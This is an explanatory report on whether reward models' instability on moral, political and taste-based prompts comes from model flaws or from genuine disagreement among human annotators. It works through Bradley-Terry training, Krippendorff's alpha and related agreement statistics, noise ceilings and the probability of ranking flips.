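# Reward model fragility on value-laden prompts: model flaw or label disagreement?

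## Reward models, value-laden prompts and the two explanations

A reward model is a language model that developers train on human comparisons to give each answer to a prompt a single score. It stands in for human raters, who are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer a chatbot produces during training. On prompts about morals, politics, harm or taste, reward models' rankings often differ from the human label, and rewording that preserves the meaning can reverse their ranking of two answers. Weak models may cause part of the problem, but the labels may also contribute, because people disagree on such questions and a single label hides the disagreement. The two causes need different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes.

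### From human choices to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a language model that can already write towards answers people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the method into four steps. First, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt. If more than one annotator ranked them, the developers then combine the rankings. Next, they train a reward model on the result. Finally, they use its scores to train the language model.

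The basic unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers and a label recording which one an annotator preferred. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for collecting these pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected through a screening test, to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors' written instructions partly determined which answer counted as better. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training data but told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same pair could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages without any labeler making a mistake.

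Many projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another, as well as which one they prefer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two common formats, a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only a winner and a loser.

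Preference labels lose more detail when several people label the same pair. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the standard practice is to keep only the majority label, so a pair on which annotators split three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed. A soft label instead records the share of annotators on each side (0.6 in the divided case, 1.0 in the unanimous one). Some datasets drop the divided pairs altogether. The original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset in which three to five people score each answer for helpfulness, left out samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later released its individual annotations with help from the dataset's creators. Few public preference datasets keep each annotator's label, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes, and this is one reason the question of this report went unmeasured for so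 long.

To turn labels into scores, developers usually start from a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. They fit that number with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The rule is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

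The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the score gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 to about 73%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Adding the same amount to every answer's score on one prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so you can learn little about which answer is better by comparing a score of 5 on one prompt with a score of 2 on another.

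Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair whose label favours answer y⁺ over answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores the two answers equally, about 0.05 if it scores the labelled winner higher by 3, and about 3.05 if it scores the labelled loser higher by 3. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and says the Bradley-Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, "not because it captures every ...".

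In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers also generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores to filter training data and compare finished systems. In all these uses, a high score does not indicate whether it came from unanimous annotators, a narrow majority or a quirk of the reward model.

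LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare answers, now do much of the work of trained reward models. In a comparison, the prompt contains instructions, the user's question and the two answers, and the judge returns a verdict. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and of one from a leading language model at less than a cent. Judges also produce labels for training reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human and AI labelling, the developers gave LLM judges nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, along with notes on how objective and how controversial each task was. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. If that is right, AI labels can look very consistent on a question that divides the public.

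### What makes a prompt value-laden

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, separate prompts that have one correct answer from prompts on which reasonable people disagree because their cultural, political or moral perspectives differ. One example of the second kind asks which country is right, Israel or Palestine. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) sought such material by asking 1,500 people to talk with various language models about values and about controversial subjects, with unguided conversations as a neutral baseline. This report calls a prompt value-laden if its best answer depends partly on moral, political, cultural or personal values. This definition is slightly broader because it includes matters of taste.

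Zhang and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. The prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says physical discipline is not an acceptable way to correct an animal, and the other begins to list acceptable ways. Someone who thinks it wrong to hit animals will probably choose the first. Someone who thinks mild force is sometimes fine, or that a chatbot should answer the question it gets, may choose the second. These people can read carefully, know the same facts about animals and still disagree.

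For comparison, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometry item in which triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle with AB as the diameter, and angle A is 14 degrees. One answer says angle B is 76 degrees and the other says 90. The angle opposite a diameter is a right angle, so C is 90 degrees and B must be 180 − 90 − 14 = 76. An annotator who picks 90 has made an error, even if every other annotator picks it too.

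The definition says "partly" because the pet question also has factual content, such as whether a given method injures the animal, and an answer can get that wrong by anybody's standards. Value-laden prompts are also distinct from contested items, which are preference pairs on which competent annotators split. People split over many things that have little to do with morals or politics. For example, another MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers differ mainly in length, 356 words against 53. Conversely, a prompt about abortion does not produce a contested item if one of the two answers is gibberish.

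### Three things people call low robustness

Complaints that reward models are unreliable on values run together three separate measurements.

The most common sign of fragility is low accuracy. A researcher takes labelled pairs of responses and counts how often the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. This requires one label per pair, and the result can be no more trustworthy than those labels.

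Fragility is a change in the ranking of two answers when the input changes but its meaning does not. The formal test used by Wu and colleagues requires the ranking to stay the same after such a change. For example, they reword "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and reword the answers in the same way. Researchers can see that a ranking has flipped without knowing which answer is better, so they can measure fragility on prompts with no agreed answer.

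A reward model's scores can also imply more agreement than exists among people. Suppose three in five annotators prefer answer A, and the model scores it 3 points above the other answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that about 95% of people would choose A, but only 60% of the annotators did. The model's ranking matches the majority's and may hold under every rewording, but its scores overstate the agreement. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good reward model would score the two answers in a divided pair equally, or favor one only slightly. Checking whether a model does this requires several labels per pair, which most datasets lack.

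### The two explanations

The dispute is partly about what counts as an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, defines error in two ways. Under a "global ground truth", each item has one correct label shared by all annotators, and an annotator who departs from it has erred. Under an "individual ground truth", annotators err only when they depart from their own considered view.

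The model-flaw explanation uses the first definition. On this view, most pairs, including value-laden ones, have a better answer by the annotators' standard, and the reward model fails to find it because it has learned shortcuts. If longer answers won more often in the training data, length predicts the label, and relying on it lowers the model's loss. Human labels are expensive, so training sets are usually small, and Wu and colleagues argue that this makes accidental patterns easy to overfit. They cite RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where the correct solution to a mathematics item always puts the result in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. A model could therefore rank the triangle pair correctly without any geometry. On moral and political prompts, the likely shortcuts would be tone, hedging or stock refusal phrases. Fragility is the best evidence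 for this explanation. When "live in the ocean" becomes "inhabit the sea" and the ranking reverses, no annotator has changed their mind, and it is hard to see how disagreement between annotators could have changed the score.

According to the label-disagreement explanation, many value-laden pairs have no single correct label. Suppose 55% of a population would choose the answer that rejects physical discipline for pets and 45% would choose the other. In a random sample of three people, the majority label will match the minority view about 43% of the time. A reward model that perfectly represented the population's preferences would be marked wrong in each of those cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more general point that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the labels, rather than a neutral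 human preference. That score then works like a hidden rule for weighing one group's wishes against another's. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that variation between people should be preserved for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). Label disagreement could also explain fragility, because when people divide evenly, the accurate score gap is close to zero and a very small disturbance can reverse the order.

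Both explanations can be true of one dataset, and even of one pair, but some disagreements fit neither. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no settled view on the question and produce an answer because the task requires one. Two such annotators may disagree without holding opposed values. Neither a better reward model nor a more careful record of their disagreement would help.

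### What turns on the answer

If the fragility comes from a flaw in the model, the remedy is ordinary engineering: cleaner and more varied training pairs, stronger base models, and training that penalises a model for scoring paraphrases differently. It is then reasonable to spend the labelling budget on one carefully checked label per pair.

If label disagreement is the cause, more of the same data will only make the model better at reproducing the majority's verdict. Developers would need to collect several labels per item and keep them all. They could then train on soft labels or build reward models that predict a distribution. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) works with models that output a mean score and a spread for each answer. Developers who mistake a real division of opinion for model error will train a chatbot to speak for one side, while those who make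 the opposite mistake will leave a defect in place.

Predicting the division does not settle what a chatbot should do about it, which is not a statistical question. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might play. First, they may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. An annotator who dissents from company policy on the pet question is then simply wrong, and a single label is appropriate even though the question is a moral one. Second, they may supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, a majority vote is defensible, because the majority of a large group of independent judges is usually right when each judge is right more often than wrong. If it concerns what a community thinks, the goal is to estimate the percentage who hold each view, and high scores on the usual statistics of annotator agreement are no longer a sign of quality. Third,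 annotators may hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature whose vote also binds those who lost.

That last role requires a random or representative sample of the public. InstructGPT's labelers were contractors selected with a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

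## Krippendorff's alpha and other measures of annotator agreement

The simplest measure of annotator agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is hard to interpret because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who choose between answers A and B by tossing coins will agree about half the time, and two who each pick A nine times in ten out of habit will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Statisticians have proposed many coefficients that correct for chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, cite a count of 43 for unordered categories, most of them for two annotators only. Krippendorff's alpha is one of the most widely used. A low alpha on preference data doesn't by itself show that the labels are bad or that the question is subjective, though people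 often read it as proof of one or the other.

### How alpha works

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha for content analysis, in which several people sort articles, broadcasts or speeches into categories. The coefficient compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

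α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the expected disagreement. If annotators never disagree, D_o is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree as often as chance predicts, alpha is 0, and if they disagree more often than that, it is negative.

To find D_o, you take every pair of labels that two annotators gave to the same item and average the distance between the labels. To find D_e, you put all the labels from all the items into one hat and work out the average distance between two labels drawn from it. In symbols:

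D_o = (1 / n) Σ o(c, k) δ²(c, k)

D_e = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ n(c) n(k) δ²(c, k)

Both sums run over all combinations of labels c and k. The total number of pooled labels is n, n(c) is how many of them are c, o(c, k) is how often c and k occur together on the same item, and δ² is the squared distance between c and k.

The distance between two labels depends on their type. For nominal labels, which have no order, δ² is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. For interval labels, such as grades with equal steps, δ² is the squared difference (c − k)². For ordinal labels, which have an order but no fixed step size, the distance between two different ranks is the number of times annotators used the ranks between them, plus half the number of times they used each of the two ranks themselves, and δ² is the square of that total. In Krippendorff's example, annotators used rank 1 nine times, rank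 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times, so the distance from rank 1 to rank 3 is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5.

The choice of distance makes a large difference on scales that record the strength of a preference. Under the nominal distance, a disagreement between "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" counts as much as one between "A is much better" and "B is much better". With the interval distance on a five-point scale, the squared distances are 1 and 16. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most disagreements were one step apart. Alpha is 0.48 with the nominal distance and 0.76 with the ordinal one, so you can't compare alphas from two studies without knowing which distance each used.

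Alpha can also be calculated when labels are missing, which matters because a preference dataset rarely has the same people label every item. If an item has m labels, each label forms m − 1 pairs with the others, and the formula weights each pair by 1/(m − 1). Every label therefore has a total weight of 1, whether its item has three labels or five. The calculation excludes items with only one label, since there is nothing to compare it with. One of Krippendorff's examples has four annotators and twelve items. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing, and one of the other 41 is the only label on its item, so the calculation uses 40.

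### The same raw agreement, two values of alpha

With two annotators, two possible labels and nothing missing, the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) · o(A, B) / (n(A) · n(B))

and o(A, B) is simply the number of items on which the annotators split.

Suppose two annotators label ten preference pairs. Both choose A on five pairs, both choose B on three, and they split on two. Call this the balanced set. There are 20 labels, 12 of them A and 8 of them B, so

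α = 1 − (19 × 2) / (12 × 8) = 0.60.

Now suppose that both choose A on eight pairs and they again split on two. In this lopsided set, 18 labels are A and 2 are B, so

α = 1 − (19 × 2) / (18 × 2) = −0.06.

Raw agreement is 80% in both sets, so the difference in alpha comes from the expected disagreement. Two labels drawn at random from the balanced set differ about 51% of the time, so a 20% disagreement rate is much better than chance. Two labels drawn from the lopsided set differ only 19% of the time, so the same 20% rate is no better than chance. This is called the prevalence effect. When one label is very common, a few disagreements are enough to bring alpha close to zero. For example, if two annotators label four items and both choose A on three but split on the fourth, alpha is exactly 0.

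The low value makes sense because, in the lopsided set, whenever one annotator chose B, the other disagreed. The data therefore contain no evidence that the two share an idea of what makes B better. If the labels were "harmless" and "harmful", with "harmful" as the rare one, you would want to know this before trusting any single report of harm.

For preference pairs, though, A and B are often just positions on a screen. Suppose A was always the answer from a newer chatbot, and the researchers had shuffled the order. The same judgments would then come out as roughly four AA, four BB and two splits. The hat would hold ten labels of each kind, and alpha would be 1 − 38/100 = 0.62, although no annotator had changed their mind. Shuffling brings the expected disagreement close to one half in any large set of choices without ties, which gives a handy approximation:

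α ≈ 2 × (raw agreement) − 1.

So 80% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.6, and 70% to about 0.4. The approximation doesn't apply to ratings of single answers, such as whether an answer is harmful, because there is no order to shuffle and the prevalence effect remains.

### The 0.667 and 0.800 thresholds

Krippendorff customarily requires an alpha of at least 0.800. In a textbook passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he treats 0.667 as the lowest acceptable limit, and only for tentative conclusions. He wants alpha to show that other people following the same instructions would have produced much the same data. Agreement better than chance is not enough to show this. Hayes and Krippendorff call the usual null hypothesis of chance agreement irrelevant, because the question is how far the data fall short of perfect reliability and whether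 the conclusions still hold despite that.

The minimum acceptable values of alpha are conventions. Hayes and Krippendorff let the minimum depend on the research problem, and they apply it to the range of plausible values as well as to the point estimate. The 95% interval for their newspaper ratings runs from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate about a 1% chance that the true value is below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it is below 0.80, so the ratings would meet a minimum of 0.70 but not one of 0.80.

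In shuffled preference data, by the approximation above, an alpha of 0.667 requires two annotators to choose the same answer 83% of the time, and 0.800 requires 90%. It takes very little dissent to miss these marks. Suppose that on every pair a share p of the population prefers one of the answers. Two people picked at random will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and putting this into the approximation gives

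α ≈ (2p − 1)².

If nine people in ten favour the same answer on every pair, alpha is 0.64, which is below Krippendorff's lower limit. An 80% majority on every pair gives 0.36, and a 60% majority gives 0.04. An alpha of 0.800 requires a majority of about 95%. Few moral or political questions produce majorities that large, so a preference dataset on such questions could fail the thresholds even if every annotator were careful and sincere.

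### Kappa, AC1 and the intraclass correlation

Several of alpha's rivals start from raw agreement, a, and subtract the agreement expected by chance, e:

coefficient = (a − e) / (1 − e).

These measures differ in how they calculate expected agreement, e. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, compares two annotators and uses each one's own label frequencies. If one chooses A 90% of the time and the other 70%, their expected agreement on A is 63%. Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two annotators, uses the pooled frequencies instead. For nominal labels, it is nearly the same as alpha, which adds a correction for small samples. Gwet's AC1 assumes that people guess only on items they find hard, and that there are few of these when one label dominates. With two labels, one of which has a share q, its expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), which shrinks as one label becomes more dominant, whereas kappa's grows.

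| Coefficient | Balanced set (5 AA, 3 BB, 2 split) | Lopsided set (8 AA, 2 split) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa, if each annotator chose A in one of the two splits | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa, if the same annotator chose A in both splits | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The two rows for Cohen's kappa illustrate an objection that Hayes and Krippendorff raise against it. When the same annotator chooses A in both splits, that annotator leans towards A more than the other does, which is a systematic disagreement. Cohen's kappa still goes up, because its baseline includes each annotator's leaning, while alpha and Fleiss' kappa don't change.

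AC1 is more contentious. According to *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, almost all experts regard raw agreement as the most flawed index, but they disagree about which correction for chance is legitimate. AC1 gives 0.76 to a set in which the annotators never agreed on a B label. That score is reasonable if you want to know how often two people's labels will match, but misleading if you want to rely on the B labels. The choice of correction hardly matters for shuffled preference pairs. Each label makes up about half the data, so e is about one half under all of these rules and all the coefficients are about 2a − 1.

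The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical grades. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between items rather than differences between annotators grading the same item. One version applies to a single annotator's grade and another to the average of a panel's grades, and the two can lead to very different conclusions about the same data.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, report most of these statistics for one group of annotators. The project, at the AI company Cohere, was about rerankers, which sort search results. The 46 annotators were paid contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they judged. They answered four questions about how well a document met a search query, such as whether it fully resolved the query on its own, and their answers gave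 the document a grade from 0 to 4. At least three people graded each of the 2,268 documents, without knowing which reranker had chosen it. Schmidt and colleagues also worked out which of two rerankers' lists each annotator's grades favoured, and counted that list as the annotator's pick.

| Labels | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Grades from 0 to 4 | Two annotators within one step of each other | 77.8% |
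| Grades from 0 to 4 | Krippendorff's alpha, interval distance | 0.571 |
| Grades from 0 to 4 | ICC, single annotator | 0.572 |
| Grades from 0 to 4 | ICC, panel mean | 0.802 |
| Picks between two lists | Raw agreement | 72.1% |
| Picks between two lists | Fleiss' kappa | 0.421 |
| Whether a document fully resolves the query (yes or no) | Kappa | 0.411 |
| Whether a document fully resolves the query (yes or no) | Gwet's AC1 | 0.846 |

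The alpha of 0.571 refers to grades of single documents and the kappa of 0.421 to picks between lists, so the table doesn't show that alpha is a more generous measure than kappa. For the picks, the approximation for shuffled pairs gives 2 × 0.721 − 1 = 0.44, close to the reported kappa. The picks were also unusually hard. In 221 of the 311 comparisons, Schmidt and colleagues had chosen the lists because two ways of scoring search results gave opposite answers about which list was better. Agreement depends on the items as well as the people, and close comparisons lower it.

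The last two rows show the prevalence effect in real data. Annotators said a document fully resolved the query in only 11.8% of cases. Both coefficients are consistent with raw agreement of about 88%, but kappa is 0.411 and AC1 is 0.846. Agreement on the same answers could therefore look poor or excellent, depending on which coefficient a paper reports.

The grades are unreliable by Krippendorff's standard, since the 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.535 to 0.604, entirely below his 0.667 threshold. A single bad annotator can't be the reason, because alpha stays between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator is left out. The task also doesn't seem especially value-laden, as people with relevant degrees were judging whether a text answers a question. Low agreement on a moral prompt is therefore weak evidence that the moral content caused the disagreement, unless you also know how well the same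 annotators agree on ordinary prompts.

### Why a panel can be reliable when its members are not

The single-annotator ICC of 0.572 means that about 57% of the variation in grades comes from the documents and 43% from differences between people grading the same document. Averaging three independent grades leaves the variation between documents alone and divides the rest by three. The reliability of the average is then

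0.572 / (0.572 + 0.428/3) ≈ 0.80,

which is very close to the 0.802 that Schmidt and colleagues report. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is the reliability of one annotator and k the number of annotators, the panel's reliability is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Five annotators of the same quality would reach 0.87, and ten would reach 0.93. This is why Schmidt and colleagues use the average grade as their label. A developer whose individual labels are mediocre can often get a dependable one by paying for more labels and averaging them.

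Averaging more annotators' grades raises reliability only if the annotators share some signal. When r is 0.1, three annotators reach a reliability of 0.25 and twenty reach 0.69. When r is 0, because the population divides evenly on every item, the formula gives 0 for a panel of any size. The formula also assumes that annotators' deviations are independent. If all of them give longer answers higher grades, averaging doesn't remove that habit, and it appears in the ICC as a real difference between the answers.

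An average can be reliable even when annotators disagree. If half a population scores an answer 0 and the other half scores it 4, a large panel will have a steady average of 2, though nobody gave that score. The average would be the same if everyone scored it 2. Hayes and Krippendorff raise a related problem with Cronbach's alpha, an older statistic sometimes confused with Krippendorff's. They accept it as a measure of how reliable an average is, but not of agreement, because it is insensitive to how closely the judgments match. If one annotator graded every answer one point higher than another, Cronbach's alpha would be perfect even though the two never gave the same grade.

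### What a low alpha cannot show

Imagine four annotators who label ten pairs on questions like the one about physically disciplining a pet. Two of them think a chatbot should decline to describe such methods, and two think it should answer what the user asked. The order of the answers is shuffled, so that across the ten pairs each camp chooses A five times and B five times. Every pair splits two against two. The hat holds 20 As and 20 Bs. Each item has six possible pairings of annotators, of which four disagree, so the observed disagreement is 0.667. The expected disagreement is 0.513, and

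α = 1 − 0.667 / 0.513 = −0.30.

These data are terrible by the usual standard, but the same four people might give the same 40 labels if asked again next month.

The same 40 labels could come from vague instructions. Suppose the annotators are told only to pick the "better" answer, and two take this to mean more helpful while the other two take it to mean safer. All four might agree completely about which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Clearer instructions would then raise alpha to 1, but they would not resolve a real disagreement about how to treat animals.

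Careless annotators would usually produce an alpha near 0 rather than −0.30, but a negative alpha is not a reliable test for systematic disagreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) does describe negative values as a sign of such disagreement. However, the −0.30 depends on every panel dividing exactly in half. If one annotator consistently opposed the other three, with the labels still balanced, alpha would be 0.03. If you drew many panels of four at random from an evenly split population, some would divide four to none or three to one, and alpha would again be about 0, the value for coin-tossing. In the lopsided set above, two stray labels were enough to make alpha slightly negative.

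At higher values the causes of disagreement are just as hard to separate. If annotators would all prefer the same answer but are tired and click at random on one pair in five, each gives the shared answer 90% of the time, and alpha is about 0.64. Alpha is also about 0.64 if the annotators are attentive but come from a population in which one person in ten holds the minority view on every pair. More careful annotation would remove the disagreement only in the first case, where the reward model's training labels contain mistakes. In the second, the labels accurately record a minority opinion.

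A single alpha for a whole dataset also doesn't show where the disagreement is. An alpha of 0.6 could come from a dataset in which every pair has an 89% majority, or from one in which annotators agree perfectly on 60% of the pairs and choose as if at random on the rest. In the second case, the divided pairs may be mostly the value-laden ones, and researchers would have to compute alpha separately for each kind of prompt to find out.

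Krippendorff's guide to coding software, *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability, which is whether one person gives the same labels when coding the same material again, from replicability, which is whether different people independently arrive at the same labels. Alpha between annotators measures replicability, so a low alpha can reflect inconsistent individuals, different readings of the material or ambiguous instructions. Krippendorff defines accuracy as agreement with a trusted standard, which rarely exists. High agreement does not prove accuracy, since two annotators who always choose the longer answer will have an alpha of 1. Krippendorff's *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement to report alongside alpha.

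### Bad data or a subjective task

In content analysis, disagreement between coders is mainly a defect. The researcher wants to draw conclusions about newspapers or speeches, and if the labels depend on who did the coding, the conclusions will too. The standard response to a low alpha is to find the cause, rewrite the instructions and try again. *Taming our wild data*, a paper on coding discourse, treats disagreement among raters of subjective language in much the same way, as a problem with causes and solutions.

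He et al., writing about labels for language models, say instead that low agreement may reveal an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations or inconsistent annotators. They say the aim on subjective tasks is sometimes to understand how different people reach their decisions, rather than to find the correct label. A stronger position is that variation between people is worth preserving for its own sake. On that view, a high alpha on a moral question might be a reason to suspect that the annotators were too alike.

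Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned the 0.8 cut-off for computational linguistics because the field doesn't use labels as content analysts did in the 1970s. Content analysts correlated one variable with another, while computational linguists mostly use labels to train and test programs. Reidsma and Carletta found that a learning program can tolerate quite low agreement if the disagreements look like random noise, because there is no pattern in them to learn. Systematic disagreements are more dangerous because the program learns them too, and this can happen even when agreement reaches 0.8. This is a good argument against relying on a threshold for reward models, which also learn from labels. Developers would still have to decide whether a systematic difference between annotators is a bias to remove or an opinion to keep.

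Krippendorff's conditions allow more diversity among coders than his thresholds suggest. He asks for enough coders to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand the results, and says that two may be too few. He also warns against raising agreement artificially by choosing coders who know each other well, giving them thorough but undocumented training, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, or settling doubtful cases by consensus. A developer under pressure to report an alpha of 0.800 on value-laden prompts could do all of these, which would increase agreement among the annotators but leave the public as divided as before. Dropping contested items would raise alpha even more effectively; in the balanced set, removing the two split pairs raises it from 0.60 to 1. This violates Hayes and Krippendorff's requirement that the items be a random sample of the data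 in question.

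## What each explanation predicts: accuracy limits, score gaps and flips

When annotators split on a preference pair, no reward model can match all their labels, so the split limits any model's accuracy. It also determines how far apart the two scores should be, and therefore how easily a rewording can reverse their order. Researchers can use basic probability to derive testable predictions from these effects.

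### The accuracy limit

Suppose 60% of a population prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that represents this population perfectly will rank A higher, and it will match a randomly chosen person's label 60% of the time. A model that ranks B higher will match 40% of the time, so 60% is the highest possible accuracy. Researchers call such a limit a noise ceiling.

The ceiling rises if the test uses majority labels, because a panel sides with the population's majority more often than one person does. With three annotators, A wins if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

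0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%.

The same calculation for five annotators gives 68.3%. Even a panel of 101 people would favour B about 2% of the time.

| Share of people who prefer A | Ceiling, one label | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
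| 95% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A benchmark's accuracy ceiling is the average of the ceilings for its pairs. If 70% of the pairs have a 95% majority and the rest have a 60% majority, a perfect model scores 84.5% against single labels. A model that scores 80% on this benchmark is therefore only 4.5 points below the ceiling, while a model that scores 80% on arithmetic could still improve by about 20 points.

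An accuracy of 60% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how divided people are. On pairs that divide people 60 to 40, it is the highest score a model can expect against single labels. On pairs with 95% majorities, a model that scores 60% picks the majority's answer only about 61% of the time, not much better than guessing. Divided pairs also make it hard to tell good models from bad ones. On 60–40 pairs, a coin toss scores 50% and a perfect model 60%, and with 100 test pairs the standard error is about 5 points.

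To know which case applies, a researcher needs to estimate how people split, but small panels give poor estimates. Three annotators will all agree on 28% of pairs with a 60–40 split, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they will all choose the less popular response. A developer who drops every pair with a dissenting vote will therefore still keep many contested pairs, some of them with the minority's label. A researcher can also estimate the accuracy ceiling by testing how often a held-out human matches the same labels.

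### The ideal score gap

The Bradley-Terry loss has a best score gap for every split. If a share p of the labels favour A, and g is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss on the pair is

L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g).

The slope of this function is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(g) = p, which means

g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The ideal gap is 0 for an even split, 0.41 when 60% prefer A, and 2.94 when 95% do.

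Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this result. If some set of scores can reproduce the population's preference shares, Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data recovers those shares. Otherwise, training finds the scores with the closest fit in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, no set of scores can reproduce all three shares if 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and only 55% prefer A to C. The first two shares imply score gaps that add up to 0.81, so the Bradley-Terry formula requires 69% to prefer A to C.

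Contested items are also harder to learn from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues find that how quickly a model learns the scores depends on the size of the gap between them and on how well the comparisons connect the answers to one another. When the true gap is small, a model is more likely to learn the wrong order, even if nobody rewords anything.

### How a small gap becomes a flip

*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) states formally that two items change places exactly when the gap between their scores, g, crosses zero. Suppose that rewording a pair adds normally distributed noise to the gap, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The chance of a flip is then Φ(−g / s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If s is 0.5, the ranking flips 21% of the time for a pair that divides people 60 to 40. For a pair with a 95% majority, the gap is almost six standard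 deviations from zero, and the ranking practically never flips.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Flips, 60% majority | Flips, 80% majority | Flips, 95% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| 1 | 34% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 42% | 24% | 7% |

The top row matters most to the dispute. If a model's scores don't move when the wording changes, its rankings never flip, however divided the population is. Disagreement can make flips much more common, but only if the model's scores already change with the wording. These figures treat the original wording as free of noise, but it is only one of many possible wordings. If its score gap contains the same kind of noise, two wordings of a 60–40 pair will produce opposite rankings 33% of the time.

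A model's flaw has to be much larger to have a visible effect on near-unanimous pairs. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.5 to flip 20% of pairs with a 95% majority. A shift of that size moves a predicted preference from 50% to 97%. Frequent flips on items like the triangle question are therefore strong evidence of a flawed model, whereas frequent flips on the choice between a gold and a silver necklace could come from a small flaw and a divided public.

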